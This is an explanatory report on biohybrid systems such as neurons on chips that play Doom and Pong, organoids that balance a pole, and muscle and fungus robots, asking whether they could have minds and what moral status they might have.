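# Hybrids of living tissue and machines: could they have minds, and what moral status would they have?

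## Living-machine hybrids and the question of minds

A living-machine hybrid is a working system that joins living cells, tissue or a whole organism to synthetic or electronic parts. In early 2026 the Australian company Cortical Labs showed a video of one in which about 200,000 human neurons, growing in a layer on a silicon chip, controlled the main character of the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. Software turned events in the game into small electrical pulses for the cells, and turned the cells' electrical activity into movements and shots. The character wandered the corridors, fired its weapons and, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, often died. A conventional learning algorithm also contributed to the play.

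Cortical Labs grows these neurons from stem cells, which it makes from cells in a small sample of blood or skin. They are still human neurons, and human experience depends on cells of this kind firing. On the chip, they fire and receive signals from a simulated world, and their activity changes which signals arrive next. This makes people wonder whether the cells experience anything during the game. But the layer of cells has no eyes or body and no other brain regions to connect with, and a human brain has roughly 450,000 times as many neurons as the chip.

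Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, thinks it is a mistake to say that the neurons like playing. He compares it to asking whether a computer likes its reward function, the score that a learning program works to increase. Kagan has a commercial interest in that answer, though he may still be right. Scientists, ethicists and lawyers discussed lab-grown brain tissue at the Asilomar Conference in California in November 2025. The conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* judges current tissue unlikely to be conscious, partly because it lacks the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that seem essential to consciousness in mammals. But it also points out that honeybees, which many researchers now regard as possibly sentient, have fewer neurons than some of the larger lab-grown tissues.

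### What the living part does

Game-playing neurons are one part of a larger field. Biohybrid robots use living material as a motor, sensor, controller or structure, and *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* (Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues, 2024) lists working examples of most of these. The role of the living part is a more useful guide to whether such a robot could have a mind than the shape of the machine.

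When the living part of a hybrid is its motor, it is usually muscle. Engineers grow muscle cells on a soft artificial frame, which bends when the cells contract. Devices built this way can crawl, swim, grip or pump fluid, and the simplest contain no neurons. A living sensor may contain nerve cells. For instance, researchers detach an insect's antenna and wire it to an amplifier because it detects airborne chemicals so well, but the antenna has no brain to receive its signal. When the living part is the controller, neurons determine what a wheeled robot or a character in the video game *Doom* does next. These hybrids make the question of minds hardest to dismiss, because the living part does some of what a brain does in an animal.

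Other hybrids are whole organisms that carry a device, such as a jellyfish or an insect with electronics that stimulate its muscles or nerves. Mestre and colleagues call this approach top-down, in contrast to bottom-up work with extracted or lab-grown tissue. The animal already has a complete nervous system, and any mind it has predates the implant, so the open question is what the implant changes.

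Some robots contain both muscle and the neurons that drive it, so living tissue serves as both motor and controller. The boundaries of the category are slightly unclear. Taken literally, the definition of a hybrid includes a person with a pacemaker, whose mind is not in doubt. Xenobots are small bodies made entirely of living cells in a shape that a computer designed. They are not hybrids, because they have no synthetic part, but they are engineered living machines and belong in the discussion as a boundary case. Brain tissue in a dish becomes a hybrid only when someone connects it to a machine.

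Terms for wired neural tissue have multiplied. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list "organoid intelligence", "wetware computing", "hybrid intelligence" and several more in their survey of the field, *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. They note that researchers have defined even the title term in conflicting ways. Some of these names include the word "intelligence", which is a reason to describe the systems by their parts instead.

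### From a skin cell to a neuron

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes, but different genes are active in different types of cell. Biologists can reset this pattern by reprogramming skin or blood cells into induced pluripotent stem cells. These resemble the cells of a very early embryo and can divide indefinitely and become any tissue in the body. Biologists then steer them to become neurons.

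*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to turn stem cells into neurons. The slower one imitates development. The stem cells spend about twelve days in a fluid containing two chemicals that block the signals that would turn them into other tissues. They form clusters called neural rosettes, arranged much like the early embryonic nervous system. A growth factor then steers them towards becoming cells of the front part of the brain, and after 30 to 33 days about a million of them can be placed on a chip. Widespread electrical activity appears at roughly day 80. The faster method uses a virus to insert an extra copy of a single gene, NGN2, which converts stem cells directly into neurons when a drug switches it on. Those cells typically become active between days 14 and 24. In an older method that needs no stem cells, the researchers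 dissect the cortex of a mouse embryo, separate its cells and spread some 800,000 of them on each chip.

All three routes produce a neuronal culture, a flat layer of living neurons. The cells grow branches, connect to one another and start to fire without outside stimulation. They need constant warmth, nutrients and waste removal. The units that Cortical Labs sells can keep a culture alive for up to six months.

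### Organoids and assembloids

If the stem cells start as a small ball instead of a flat sheet, they form structures like the neural tube, which develops into the brain and spinal cord in an embryo. Stem cells inside these structures produce several types of neuron, which roughly organise themselves. The result is a neural organoid, a three-dimensional tissue a few millimetres wide that models part of the nervous system. *A nomenclature consensus for nervous system organoids and assembloids* (Paşca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2022) makes self-organisation part of the definition, which excludes mature neurons that someone has merely packed together in three dimensions.

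Biologists can let a neural organoid develop unguided, which produces a mixture of cell types from different regions of the nervous system, or add chemical signals that guide the tissue towards one region, such as the cortex, the retina or the spinal cord. Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025) explain in *A framework for neural organoids, assembloids and transplantation studies* that human neurons in a dish largely keep to the timetable of human development, so experiments often run for hundreds of days. Some organoids have lived for nearly two years.

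Organoids stay small because they have no blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surface, and in tissue more than a few millimetres across they do not reach the centre, where the cells often die. One way round this limit is to fuse two or more organoids into an assembloid. Nerve fibres grow from one organoid into the next, so a pulse applied to the first travels through the others in sequence. Most current assembloids combine two to four types of organoid. Researchers are also trying to grow blood vessels inside the tissue, which would allow larger organoids if it succeeds.

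Popular accounts call all of this "mini-brains". The 2022 naming guide strongly discourages the term, with good reason. An organoid of the cortex models some features of one brain region, and nobody has grown even a very simple whole brain from stem cells.

### How a chip reads and stimulates neurons

A neuron keeps its inside at a slightly different voltage from the fluid around it. When its inputs push that voltage far enough, channels in the cell's membrane open, charged atoms rush through, and the voltage flips and recovers within a few thousandths of a second. This spike, or action potential, travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it makes those neurons more or less likely to spike. Synapses can strengthen or weaken with use, which is how a network's past affects its later behaviour.

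A microelectrode array is a chip with small electrodes on its surface, and the tissue sits on top of it. When a neuron near an electrode spikes, the voltage in the surrounding fluid shifts slightly and the electrode picks up the change. A program detects these brief shifts and discards the rest of the signal, leaving a list of which electrode picked up each spike and when. The electrodes can also stimulate the tissue, since a short pulse of current through one of them makes nearby neurons more likely to fire. The experimenter chooses the electrode and the strength, length and frequency of the pulses.

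Electrodes give a coarse view of the tissue. Cortical Labs' current device, the CL1, has 64 electrodes, 60 of which users can operate, beneath a culture of about 800,000 neurons (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*). That is more than 13,000 neurons per usable electrode. Research chips can be far denser. The one in *Emergence of Deviance Detection in Cortical Cultures* has 26,400 electrodes spaced 17.5 thousandths of a millimetre apart, and can record from 1,024 of them at once, 20,000 times a second. Even with a high-density chip, Kagan and colleagues could not tell in real time whether a pulse had struck a neuron's body or one of its branches.

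To make the tissue do a task, engineers put software on both sides of it. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, write the whole arrangement as a chain of three functions:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the state of the task, such as the direction of a target. The encoder e turns x into a stimulation pattern, which one can picture as a grid with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment, with a 1 for each pulse and a 0 everywhere else. The function b is the living network's response to those pulses. The decoder d turns the resulting activity into an output y, such as "turn left". Only b is alive, and only b was not written by anyone. It also drifts over time, because the tissue changes with its own activity even without stimulation.

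The loop is open if y has no effect on what the cells receive next, and closed if it does. In a closed loop, the target's direction changes after the turn, and the system may deliver an extra burst of stimulation to mark the move as good or bad. The *Doom* setup used a closed loop, as did the 2022 Pong experiment that first made Cortical Labs widely known.

### How many neurons

The figures below give a sense of scale.

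| System | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Culture that played *Doom* | 200,000 |
| Typical culture on a CL1 | 800,000 |
| Neural organoid | 100,000 (all cells) to 2 million |
| Honeybee brain | 1 million |
| Mouse brain | 68 million, of which 14 million in the cortex |
| Human brain | nearly 90 billion |

The range for organoids is wide because sources disagree. The 2025 Asilomar Conference gives one to two million neurons for today's organoids, while *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) gives up to about 100,000 cells of all kinds. Organoids vary a good deal with age and method, and the higher figure describes what they can contain, so both may be right for different tissue.

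Neuron counts are a weak guide to whether a tissue could have a mind. A bee's million neurons form distinct regions that receive signals from its eyes and antennae and control its legs and wings, and evolution has shaped the connections between them. A culture with nearly as many cells is a sheet with mostly accidental wiring. Kagan and colleagues call its architecture incredibly simple compared with that of even small animals with three-dimensional brains. Still, anyone who considers these tissues too small to be worth asking about would have to say the same of bees.

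### Alive, responsive, learning, conscious, sentient

People discussing hybrids often confuse five properties, treating evidence for one as evidence for the next.

The easiest thing to establish about these hybrids is that their tissue is alive. The muscle in a swimming robot takes in nutrients, repairs itself and can die. The same is true of yeast, and hardly anyone takes that as a sign that yeast has a mind.

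A system responds when a change outside it produces a change in it. A response does not require life, since a thermostat responds to temperature, and it does not show that the system perceives anything. Cells in a retinal organoid react to light using some of the same chemistry as the cells in an eye, but Paşca and colleagues use this example to warn researchers against saying that tissue sees when it responds to light.

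A system learns when its past leaves a lasting change in how it responds. For neurons on chips, the usual evidence of learning is an improving score. Zhou and colleagues use "learning" only for changes in living tissue that raise measured performance, and "training" for the adjustment of artificial networks by an algorithm. This distinction concerns mechanism and leaves open whether either process involves any experience. Improvement alone doesn't show that it does, since a spam filter also improves with practice.

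A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is "something it is like" to be that system, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard in the 1970s. The taste of coffee is an experience, and so is a vague dream. The definition does not include intelligence, so a system could have either one without the other.

Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, comfort or fear. A being might have experiences without being sentient. One can at least imagine a being that sees patches of colour and is indifferent to all of them.

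The word "sentience" has caused confusion in this field. When Kagan and colleagues used it in the title of the Pong paper, they meant being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They took the definition from earlier work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, who state explicitly that it does not concern subjective experience. By that definition, a thermostat that adjusted its own settings would arguably be sentient. "Reward" and "punishment" can also be misread as implying subjective experience. In these experiments, they refer to patterns of pulses that follow a right or wrong move, and whether either pattern feels like anything is an open question. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by calling the two kinds of feedback "reinforcing" and "plasticity inducing".

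Moral status is an ethical notion that instruments cannot detect. A being has moral status, and is called a moral patient, if it counts morally for its own sake and not only because it matters to someone else. Smashing a laboratory's CL1 would wrong its owners, and might wrong the donor of its cells, even if the cultured neurons had no moral status. If they did, there would be a further objection on the culture's own behalf. A being can have moral status without having the rights of a person. Most people think a mouse has some moral status, but still treat mice very differently from children.

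Engineers have written little about whether living-machine hybrids could have minds or moral status. When Mestre and colleagues searched the literature on biohybrid devices in May 2023, they found 1,648 publications, of which only five were relevant to the field and gave ethics more than a passing mention. Many philosophers hold that sentience is sufficient for moral status, and some hold that it is necessary. Neither view follows from the definitions, and this report discusses the arguments for and against them later.

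## Robots with living cells but no neurons

Every hybrid contains living material, so if life were enough for a mind, every hybrid would have one. Robots with living cells but no neurons are the best test of that idea, because they resemble a brain only in being alive. Most are powered by muscle. A few take their control signals from a fungus, and two related inventions, xenobots and anthrobots, consist entirely of living cells.

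### How a muscle-driven robot moves

In an animal, nerves normally trigger limb muscles to contract. A robot without nerves needs a substitute, which depends on the type of muscle it uses. Heart muscle beats spontaneously, whereas skeletal muscle, the kind that moves limbs, needs an outside trigger, as Pajouhande, Celikkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bioprinting-Enabled Customization of Biohybrid Actuators*. Twelve of the thirteen devices they compare use skeletal muscle, which lets engineers control when it contracts.

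A group at ETH Zurich describes one such robot in *Co-optimized volumetric muscle design for large dynamic deformations in versatile biohybrid robots* (Balciunaite, Michelis and colleagues, 2026). They ran a simulation that varied the arrangement of muscle and gel over hundreds of generations and kept the versions that moved furthest. The simulation converged on two layers, with muscle on the inside of the bend. The group then printed a strip of soft gel 15 mm long, 3.5 mm wide and 1 mm thick, with fine grooves along its length, and covered it with a second gel full of mouse muscle cells. Over two weeks the cells fused into fibres that lined up with the grooves. An electric field in the surrounding fluid makes the fibres shorten. The gel beneath them cannot shorten, so the strip curls, and it springs back when the muscle relaxes.

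The best strip moved 6.6 mm in one contraction and jumped 5.1 mm, a third of its own length, off the bottom of the dish. Another, which the group had made more buoyant, swam up to the surface at three pulses a second, but rose and sank again at one or two. A walking version covered 6.2 mm a second, and it walked best without pulses because the muscle happened to twitch by itself at a good pace. On a small obstacle course, it took about ten seconds to get round a corner, and when it missed the gap, it bounced off a pillar. Nobody was steering it, and the rhythm of its twitching did not change when it met the corner, so getting round does not show that it was navigating.

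Other robots are steered by a person. Chu (2026), in *Powered by muscle cells, a paper-thin robot swims through watery maze*, describes a swimmer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about the size of a stick of gum. Each of its two gel fins carries a single layer of muscle cells genetically engineered to twitch in response to light, so a fin flaps when light falls on it. The researchers chose the robot's route through a simple maze by moving a lamp over the dish by hand, and the robot followed the light at up to four body lengths a minute. The technical paper, *2D Skeletal Muscle Thin Film Actuators Enhance Efficiency of Biohybrid Robots*, adds that the robot can turn at 1,200 degrees a minute and that its muscle films work for more than 30 days, where earlier ones lasted less than ten minutes.

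The newest walkers have something closer to a nervous system. In December 2026 engineers at Northwestern University presented one nearly the size of a sugar cube, with conductive threads that carry current into two bundles of muscle (Thompson, 2026, *Walking biohybrid robots combine embedded electronics with organic muscles*). The threads also pick up signals from the muscle, completing a feedback loop, but electronics do what nerves would do in an animal.

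### A robot steered by a fungus

In the muscle robots, the living part receives commands. *Sensorimotor control of robots mediated by electrophysiological measurements of fungal mycelia* (2024) describes two robots, one soft and one wheeled, in which the living part supplies the control signal instead. Engineers at Cornell University put electrodes into a mycelium, the mass of fine threads from which mushrooms grow, and shielded the recording from vibration and electrical interference. The mycelium produces small voltage changes, some of them in rhythmic spikes. According to Tech Briefs, a program picks out the spikes and converts them into a digital control signal for the robot's motors. The program's design imitates the nerve circuits that generate rhythms such as walking in animals.

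When the researchers shone more ultraviolet light on the fungus, its signals grew stronger and the robots moved faster. Robert Shepherd, one of the engineers, said in National Geographic's *Watch this fungus control a robot* that mushrooms "really don't like light". But the fungus only produced a stronger voltage, and the engineers chose the rule that turned it into faster movement. That rule made the robot look like an animal running away. With the opposite rule, the same fungus would have brought the robot to a halt.

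Biologists also don't know what the spikes do for the fungus. *Fungal Frontiers in (Bio)sensing* (2026) treats as an open question whether they carry messages within or between cells. In *Microelectrode array measurements of fungal mycelium reveal growth-associated electrical activity* (2026), researchers let mycelium grow across a chip in three experiments and compared it with a sterile chip and with mycelium treated with a biocide. Spontaneous signals coincided with growth, and activity rose and then fell as the threads covered the electrodes. Some of the spikes may therefore be by-products of growth, even if they resemble a neuron's spikes on a graph.

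### Xenobots and anthrobots

Xenobots are made from the embryonic cells of a frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and anthrobots from unmodified adult human cells from the lining of the airways. Both are clumps of tissue too small to see clearly without a microscope. Many swim without anyone steering them, by beating the tiny hairs on their surface.

*AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment in which the biologist Douglas Blackiston and his colleagues cut xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. Nearby cells moved towards the wound and its edges contracted. Within 15 minutes the xenobots had closed the cut and become round again, and none died. When researchers placed anthrobots on damaged neural tissue in a dish, the tissue began to repair itself. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025) describes this as the most striking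 of the earlier findings. Human airway cells did not evolve to live as free-swimming clumps, so evolution cannot have directly shaped them for this behaviour.

A 2026 review, *Wetware network-based AI*, also credits xenobots with collective action and memory of their environment. The word "memory" needs some care, because the best-known demonstration relied on a fluorescent protein that researchers added to the xenobots. The protein changes permanently from green to red under light of a certain colour, so it records exposure to that light much as photographic film does.

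### Two claims about cells without neurons

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who helped create both xenobots and anthrobots, thinks scientists have tied the mind too closely to neurons. He and his colleagues make one claim about behaviour and a further one about feeling, and the evidence for the two differs greatly.

The behavioural claim is that cells without neurons pursue goals, retain information about their past and solve problems. In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) cite slime moulds that gradually stop reacting to a repeated stimulus, amoebae that show conditioned behaviour, and immune cells that respond differently to something the body has encountered before. They object that biologists call such a change "learning" in an animal but only "adaptation" in a slime mould, even when no measurement can distinguish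 the two. They argue more generally that a function can be multiply realizable, meaning that quite different mechanisms can carry it out. For example, brains and silicon chips can both do arithmetic.

The behavioural claim is plausible if any lasting effect of the past on a system's responses counts as learning. But that standard is so low that the MIT group's muscle films met it when the group exercised them with flashing light to strengthen them.

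Rouleau and Levin say researchers should consider the possibility that cells without neurons are also sentient, meaning that they have experience of any kind. Their reason is that single cells discriminate, decide and learn. They add that some theories tie feeling to how a creature ranks its needs and goals when it has to keep itself alive, which a single cell has to do too.

Schleisman and Levin (2026), in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, suggest that consciousness may come in degrees and may not depend on complexity. Their examples include the deaf-blind author Helen Keller, whose writing describes a rich inner life, and EG, a woman born without a left temporal lobe, a region important for language, who still finished graduate school and learned Russian so well that she has dreamed in it. These cases are good evidence that consciousness survives large differences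 in the senses and the brain. But Keller and EG both had human brains with billions of neurons, and Schleisman and Levin know of nobody who has reached adulthood without a brainstem, so their examples provide little evidence about a body with no neurons at all.

### Bacteria and thermostats

The main difficulty for the further claim is that the behaviour can happen without feeling. Bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards or away from chemicals, is a good test because biologists understand it well. An *E. coli* bacterium swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles to face a random direction, and swims again. Receptors on its surface bind food molecules. When more food molecules bind, an enzyme inside the cell makes less of the signal that triggers tumbling, so the current run lasts longer. Meanwhile, other enzymes attach chemical tags to the receptors, and these tags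 gradually return the tumbling rate to normal. The tags lag a few seconds behind changes in the food level, so they record how much food was there a moment ago. The bacterium tumbles less when there is more food now than a moment before, and so it drifts towards the source.

Chemistry fully explains how bacteria find food, and a short computer program can reproduce the behaviour, even though it involves a goal, a memory and solving a problem. Their success in finding food therefore gives us no particular reason to think bacteria feel anything, though this does not prove that they feel nothing.

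A thermostat has no living cells, but it measures the temperature, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap, even when someone opens a window. A more advanced model stores the temperatures of previous days and turns the heating on early, which adds memory and anticipation. Hardly anyone thinks that it feels cold. Rouleau and Levin accept that the same functional results could in theory arise without sentience.

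Some panpsychists, who think that experience is a basic feature of all matter, say that thermostats do feel something. If they are right, being alive isn't what makes a system a candidate for a mind, and a robot with a metal motor is as good a candidate as one with muscle.

### Does the same doubt apply to animals?

A better reply, from Rouleau and Levin, is that this standard would also rule out animals. Nobody observes a mouse's pain directly. A physiologist could in principle trace its flinch from skin to spinal cord to muscle without mentioning pain, just as a biochemist can explain chemotaxis without mentioning hunger. Rouleau and Levin consider it a double standard to accept behaviour as evidence of feeling in animals but not in other systems, and they want researchers to disregard what a system is made of and where it came from.

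They are right that a mechanical explanation does not rule out feeling. But the case for feeling in mice rests on what humans report about their own experience, as well as on goal-directed behaviour. Those reports connect experience with activity in particular parts of the nervous system, and general anaesthetics disrupt that activity. Mice have versions of many of the same structures, and the same drugs affect them.

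We also know from people's reports that the body does a lot without any experience that they notice. Someone with a severed spinal cord may pull a foot away from a pinprick they cannot feel, and their immune system can learn to recognise a virus without their noticing. Rouleau and Levin suggest that other tissues might have their own inner perspective, which we cannot access, just as we cannot access other people's experiences. This could be true, but it is hard to see what would count as evidence for it, and one could suggest the same about a thermostat.

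The charge of a double standard is fair in some cases. A nematode worm has 302 neurons. Anyone who thinks it has feelings merely because it crawls towards food should explain why a slime mould, which also moves towards food, has none. More demanding behaviour may be better evidence, but plants can show it too. In one experiment that Rouleau and Levin cite, pea plants with roots in two pots favoured the pot with an unpredictable supply of nutrients when the steady supply in the other was too poor. So feeling without neurons may be possible, but there is very little evidence for it.

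The muscle robots have an especially weak claim to a mind. Levin's argument starts from behaviour that they hardly show, since a lamp, a current or chance sets their direction. And if muscle cells did have feelings, they would presumably have them in a mouse's leg or a culture flask too, so attaching them to a strip of gel would not create a new mind. The fungus has a somewhat better claim because it responds to its surroundings by itself, but it did that before it was connected to a robot. Xenobots and anthrobots are the most interesting cases because their cells coordinate in a body that never existed before. Still, skin also closes its wounds, and few people think this shows that skin has a mind. Living material may turn out to be necessary for experience, which is a separate dispute, but it is not enough to make a machine a serious candidate for a mind.

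### Where the cells come from and where the robots go

Even if these robots feel nothing, the source of their cells is still an ethical concern. Of the thirteen devices that Pajouhande and colleagues compare, eight use a line of mouse muscle cells that laboratories can multiply indefinitely without using more mice. The other five use cells taken directly from animals or human donors. Two of these use cells from newborn rats, which normally die in the process, so the clearest harm to a sentient creature in this field occurs when the cells are collected, before the robot is built. With human cells, the issue is whether the donors agreed to this use. Stem cells could reduce the need for fresh tissue, but they also come from donors, and none of the thirteen devices used them.

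Mestre and colleagues imagine a company that builds drones with muscle grown from the embryonic cells of a migratory bird. Even if the company collects the cells harmlessly, demand for them could encourage poaching. The drones might also disturb other species. If every ten drones harmed one bird, a larger fleet would harm more birds.

They also worry about robots that escape control and enter the food chain. Today's muscle robots need warm, nutrient-rich fluid and would not last long outdoors. Fungi are much hardier. According to National Geographic, fungal cells can survive in very salty water, and robots that use them might one day check crop fields for poisons and pathogens. A fungus's toughness makes it practical for this work but would also make it harder to remove if it spread.

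Testing before release is also difficult because living parts vary. Mestre and colleagues point out that two biohybrid robots made by the same process may not behave alike. For example, the best of five Zurich strips moved 6.6 mm and the worst moved 0.5 mm. A safety test on one such robot would not reliably predict how the next one behaves.

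## Neurons that learn from a computer's feedback

Neurons change their connections with use, so a hybrid that contains them may get better at a task with practice. Inferring a mind from an improving score requires both that the tissue really learned and that learning is evidence of experience. Support for the first claim has become fairly good since 2022, but the second is much weaker than it appears.

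Researchers were training neurons in a dish long before the recent publicity. Schottlender and colleagues trace the work to the early 2000s, when Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom showed that feedback could change how a network of cortical cells responds. They stimulated the cells at a slow, steady rate and stopped as soon as the desired response appeared. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025) describes later work by other groups, in which cultures, typically of rat neurons, steered a simulated animal, or "animat", kept a simulated aircraft level, and controlled physical robots called hybrots.

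Neurons can control a robot without learning to control it. If a program turns every burst of activity on one side of the chip into a turn away from the wall, the robot will avoid walls from the first minute and never improve. Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008), in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, point out that some of the early animats worked this way. Another robot, however, was steered by the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish. When researchers changed the sensitivity of the sensors on one side, the tissue tended to compensate over time, although nobody had set it a goal.

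*The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* argues that the early goal-directed experiments were not robust or detailed enough to establish learning. The review is not neutral, because Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs co-wrote it and this criticism makes his own experiment look better. But his experiment did have far more controls than the early ones.

### How DishBrain played Pong

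Kagan and colleagues called their system DishBrain. It ran a one-player version of *Pong*, in which a ball bounces around a court and a paddle at one wall has to hit it. Flat cultures of cortical neurons, some from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells, controlled the paddle.

Eight electrodes in one area of the chip delivered the ball's position. Which electrode was used depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose as the ball approached, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall. Elsewhere on the chip, the researchers had assigned some patches of cells to "up" and others to "down". Every hundredth of a second, a program counted the spikes in these patches and moved the paddle up or down, depending on which group had produced more. Because one group might contain more active cells, the program also scaled the activity of both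 groups towards a common rate.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the usual voltage. Stimulation then paused for four seconds before a new ball set off in a random direction. Unlike in the later *Doom* demonstration, no learning algorithm adjusted the decoder during play, so any improvement had to come from the cells.

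### The controls and the results

Each session lasted 20 minutes. The main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. The researchers compared the first five minutes with the remaining fifteen.

The team ran the same game with three controls: a chip holding only nutrient fluid, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball, and a computer that moved the paddle using random numbers. The fluid control matters because electrodes can pick up the system's own pulses and record them as spikes. During pilot tests, the team found that its filter was letting some of these pulses through, and replaced it with one that ignored all movement signals whenever the chip was stimulating. A further test with kidney-derived cells, which do not fire, also showed no learning.

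Over 399 sessions, the mouse and human cultures improved and none of the controls did. Later in the session, both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than every control group. The random paddle moved more than the cultures' paddles but scored no better, so extra movement does not explain the result.

Kagan and colleagues report the improvement as t statistics, 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. A t statistic grows with the number of sessions, so it is a poor measure of how much play improved. Dividing it by the square root of the number of sessions gives an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations for the mouse cells and 0.9 for the human cells, conventionally considered medium and large. This calculation treats every session as independent, but the 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's tiny p-values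 suggest.

Part of the human cultures' gain was also a recovery from a bad start, since they played worse than the fluid and the random paddle in the first five minutes. At the end they had more long rallies, of over three hits, than the random paddle, but no more than the fluid or the resting cultures. The learning did not last, and the cultures seemed to start again in each new session.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses. Others got silence after a miss and then a new ball. For the rest, the ball bounced off the back wall after a miss and play carried on. These cultures had the same information about the ball's position but no feedback. Only the cultures with the usual pulses improved over time. Those that got silence still outperformed those with no feedback, but by less than the cultures with pulses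 did.

This is good evidence that feedback matters, but the three groups also received different amounts and patterns of stimulation. A stricter control would give a culture the same bursts that a playing culture receives, but at moments unrelated to its own hits and misses. Kagan and colleagues recommend testing stimulation that is disconnected from the game.

### Why random pulses might teach

It is not obvious why random pulses should teach a cell anything. Kagan and colleagues got the idea from the free energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston, who is one of the paper's authors. It holds that any self-organising system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves in ways that keep its inputs unsurprising. "Surprise" here is a quantity:

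surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the system's internal model gives to an input. An input with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits. Surprise is hard to calculate directly, so the theory works with variational free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. Pushing it down keeps surprise low as well.

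A system can do this by changing its model to fit its inputs or by acting so that its inputs fit the model. Random pulses have no pattern for a model to capture, so only action can help. In DishBrain, no pulses arrive when the culture fires in a way that moves the paddle to the ball, so the theory predicts that the culture will gradually come to fire that way. The argument doesn't assume that the pulses are unpleasant, and whether they could be is a separate moral question.

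Kagan and colleagues tested the idea by measuring the entropy of the cells' firing, which is its average surprise. As predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. But it also rose after silent feedback, and by one measure it rose to a higher level than after the pulses, even though the cells learned much less from silence. The researchers call the results supportive but not conclusive, which seems right.

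Kagan and colleagues also mention a more ordinary mechanism. Rapid, regular pulses may strengthen the connections active during a hit, while random ones may disrupt the connections that led to a miss. Connections that lead to hits would then last longer. They think this could be how the free energy principle works in cells, but the mechanism would produce learning even if the principle were false, and it doesn't require the culture to predict anything.

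### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's wording caused a bigger argument than its results did. In the paper, "sentience" means only responsiveness, but its title says without qualification that the neurons "exhibit sentience". The same journal later published a critical letter from 30 researchers, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the paper had set off a wave of positive media coverage and a widespread negative reaction among scientists.

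In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied to charges that they had oversold the work to create "media buzz", used unsupported terms and left out earlier research. They said they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary". Researchers writing about the free energy principle use "surprise" and "belief" as names for mathematical quantities, and they said they had used "sentience" in a similarly technical way. They had added a clear definition after readers commented on an early draft, and they proposed that future papers include glossaries. They accepted that their introduction had not cited some of the earlier studies, and said this was for lack of space.

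The reply shows that the word had a definition, and scientists do often give ordinary words technical meanings. It is less convincing about the title. People use "sentience" when they want to know whether something can suffer, and a reader who sees it in a headline won't know the technical definition. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the word in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because some writers use it for mere responsiveness, and he cites Kagan and colleagues as his example. One outside expert, in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), liked the experiment but described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses", which fits the data and makes no claim about feeling.

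### Organoids that balance a pole

A flat culture has little of a brain's structure, so Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried organoids made from mouse stem cells. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, they gave the organoids a standard problem from control engineering. The task is to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right, much as a person balances a ruler on one palm.

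The team first stimulated each neuron it could detect 50 times and recorded which others fired in response. It then chose two neurons to receive pulses whose rate encoded the pole's angle, and two whose firing pushed the cart. It set aside another 5 to 12 for training. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. The organoid received no training pulses during an attempt. After each attempt, the software compared the average duration of the last five attempts with that of the last twenty, and sent a brief burst of pulses to the training neurons only if the five-attempt average was lower.

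The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the neurons received no burst. In the second, five training neurons received the burst in random order. In the third, the adaptive condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, chose a pair of neurons based on which pairs had preceded improvement. The organoids played for about 15 minutes, then rested for 45. Robbins and colleagues called a 15-minute cycle proficient if the 90th percentile of its attempt times was at least 20.5 seconds. They based this threshold on the top 1% of results from the best controller that pushed the cart at random.

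| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive only | 141 | 45.4% |

In one experiment, the time the pole stayed balanced rose from about 10 seconds to more than 60. The neurons' responses also changed in a way that suited the task. In one proficient organoid, the output neurons' activity had no clear relation to the pole's angle early in a cycle, but later it varied smoothly with the angle, centred on the upright position.

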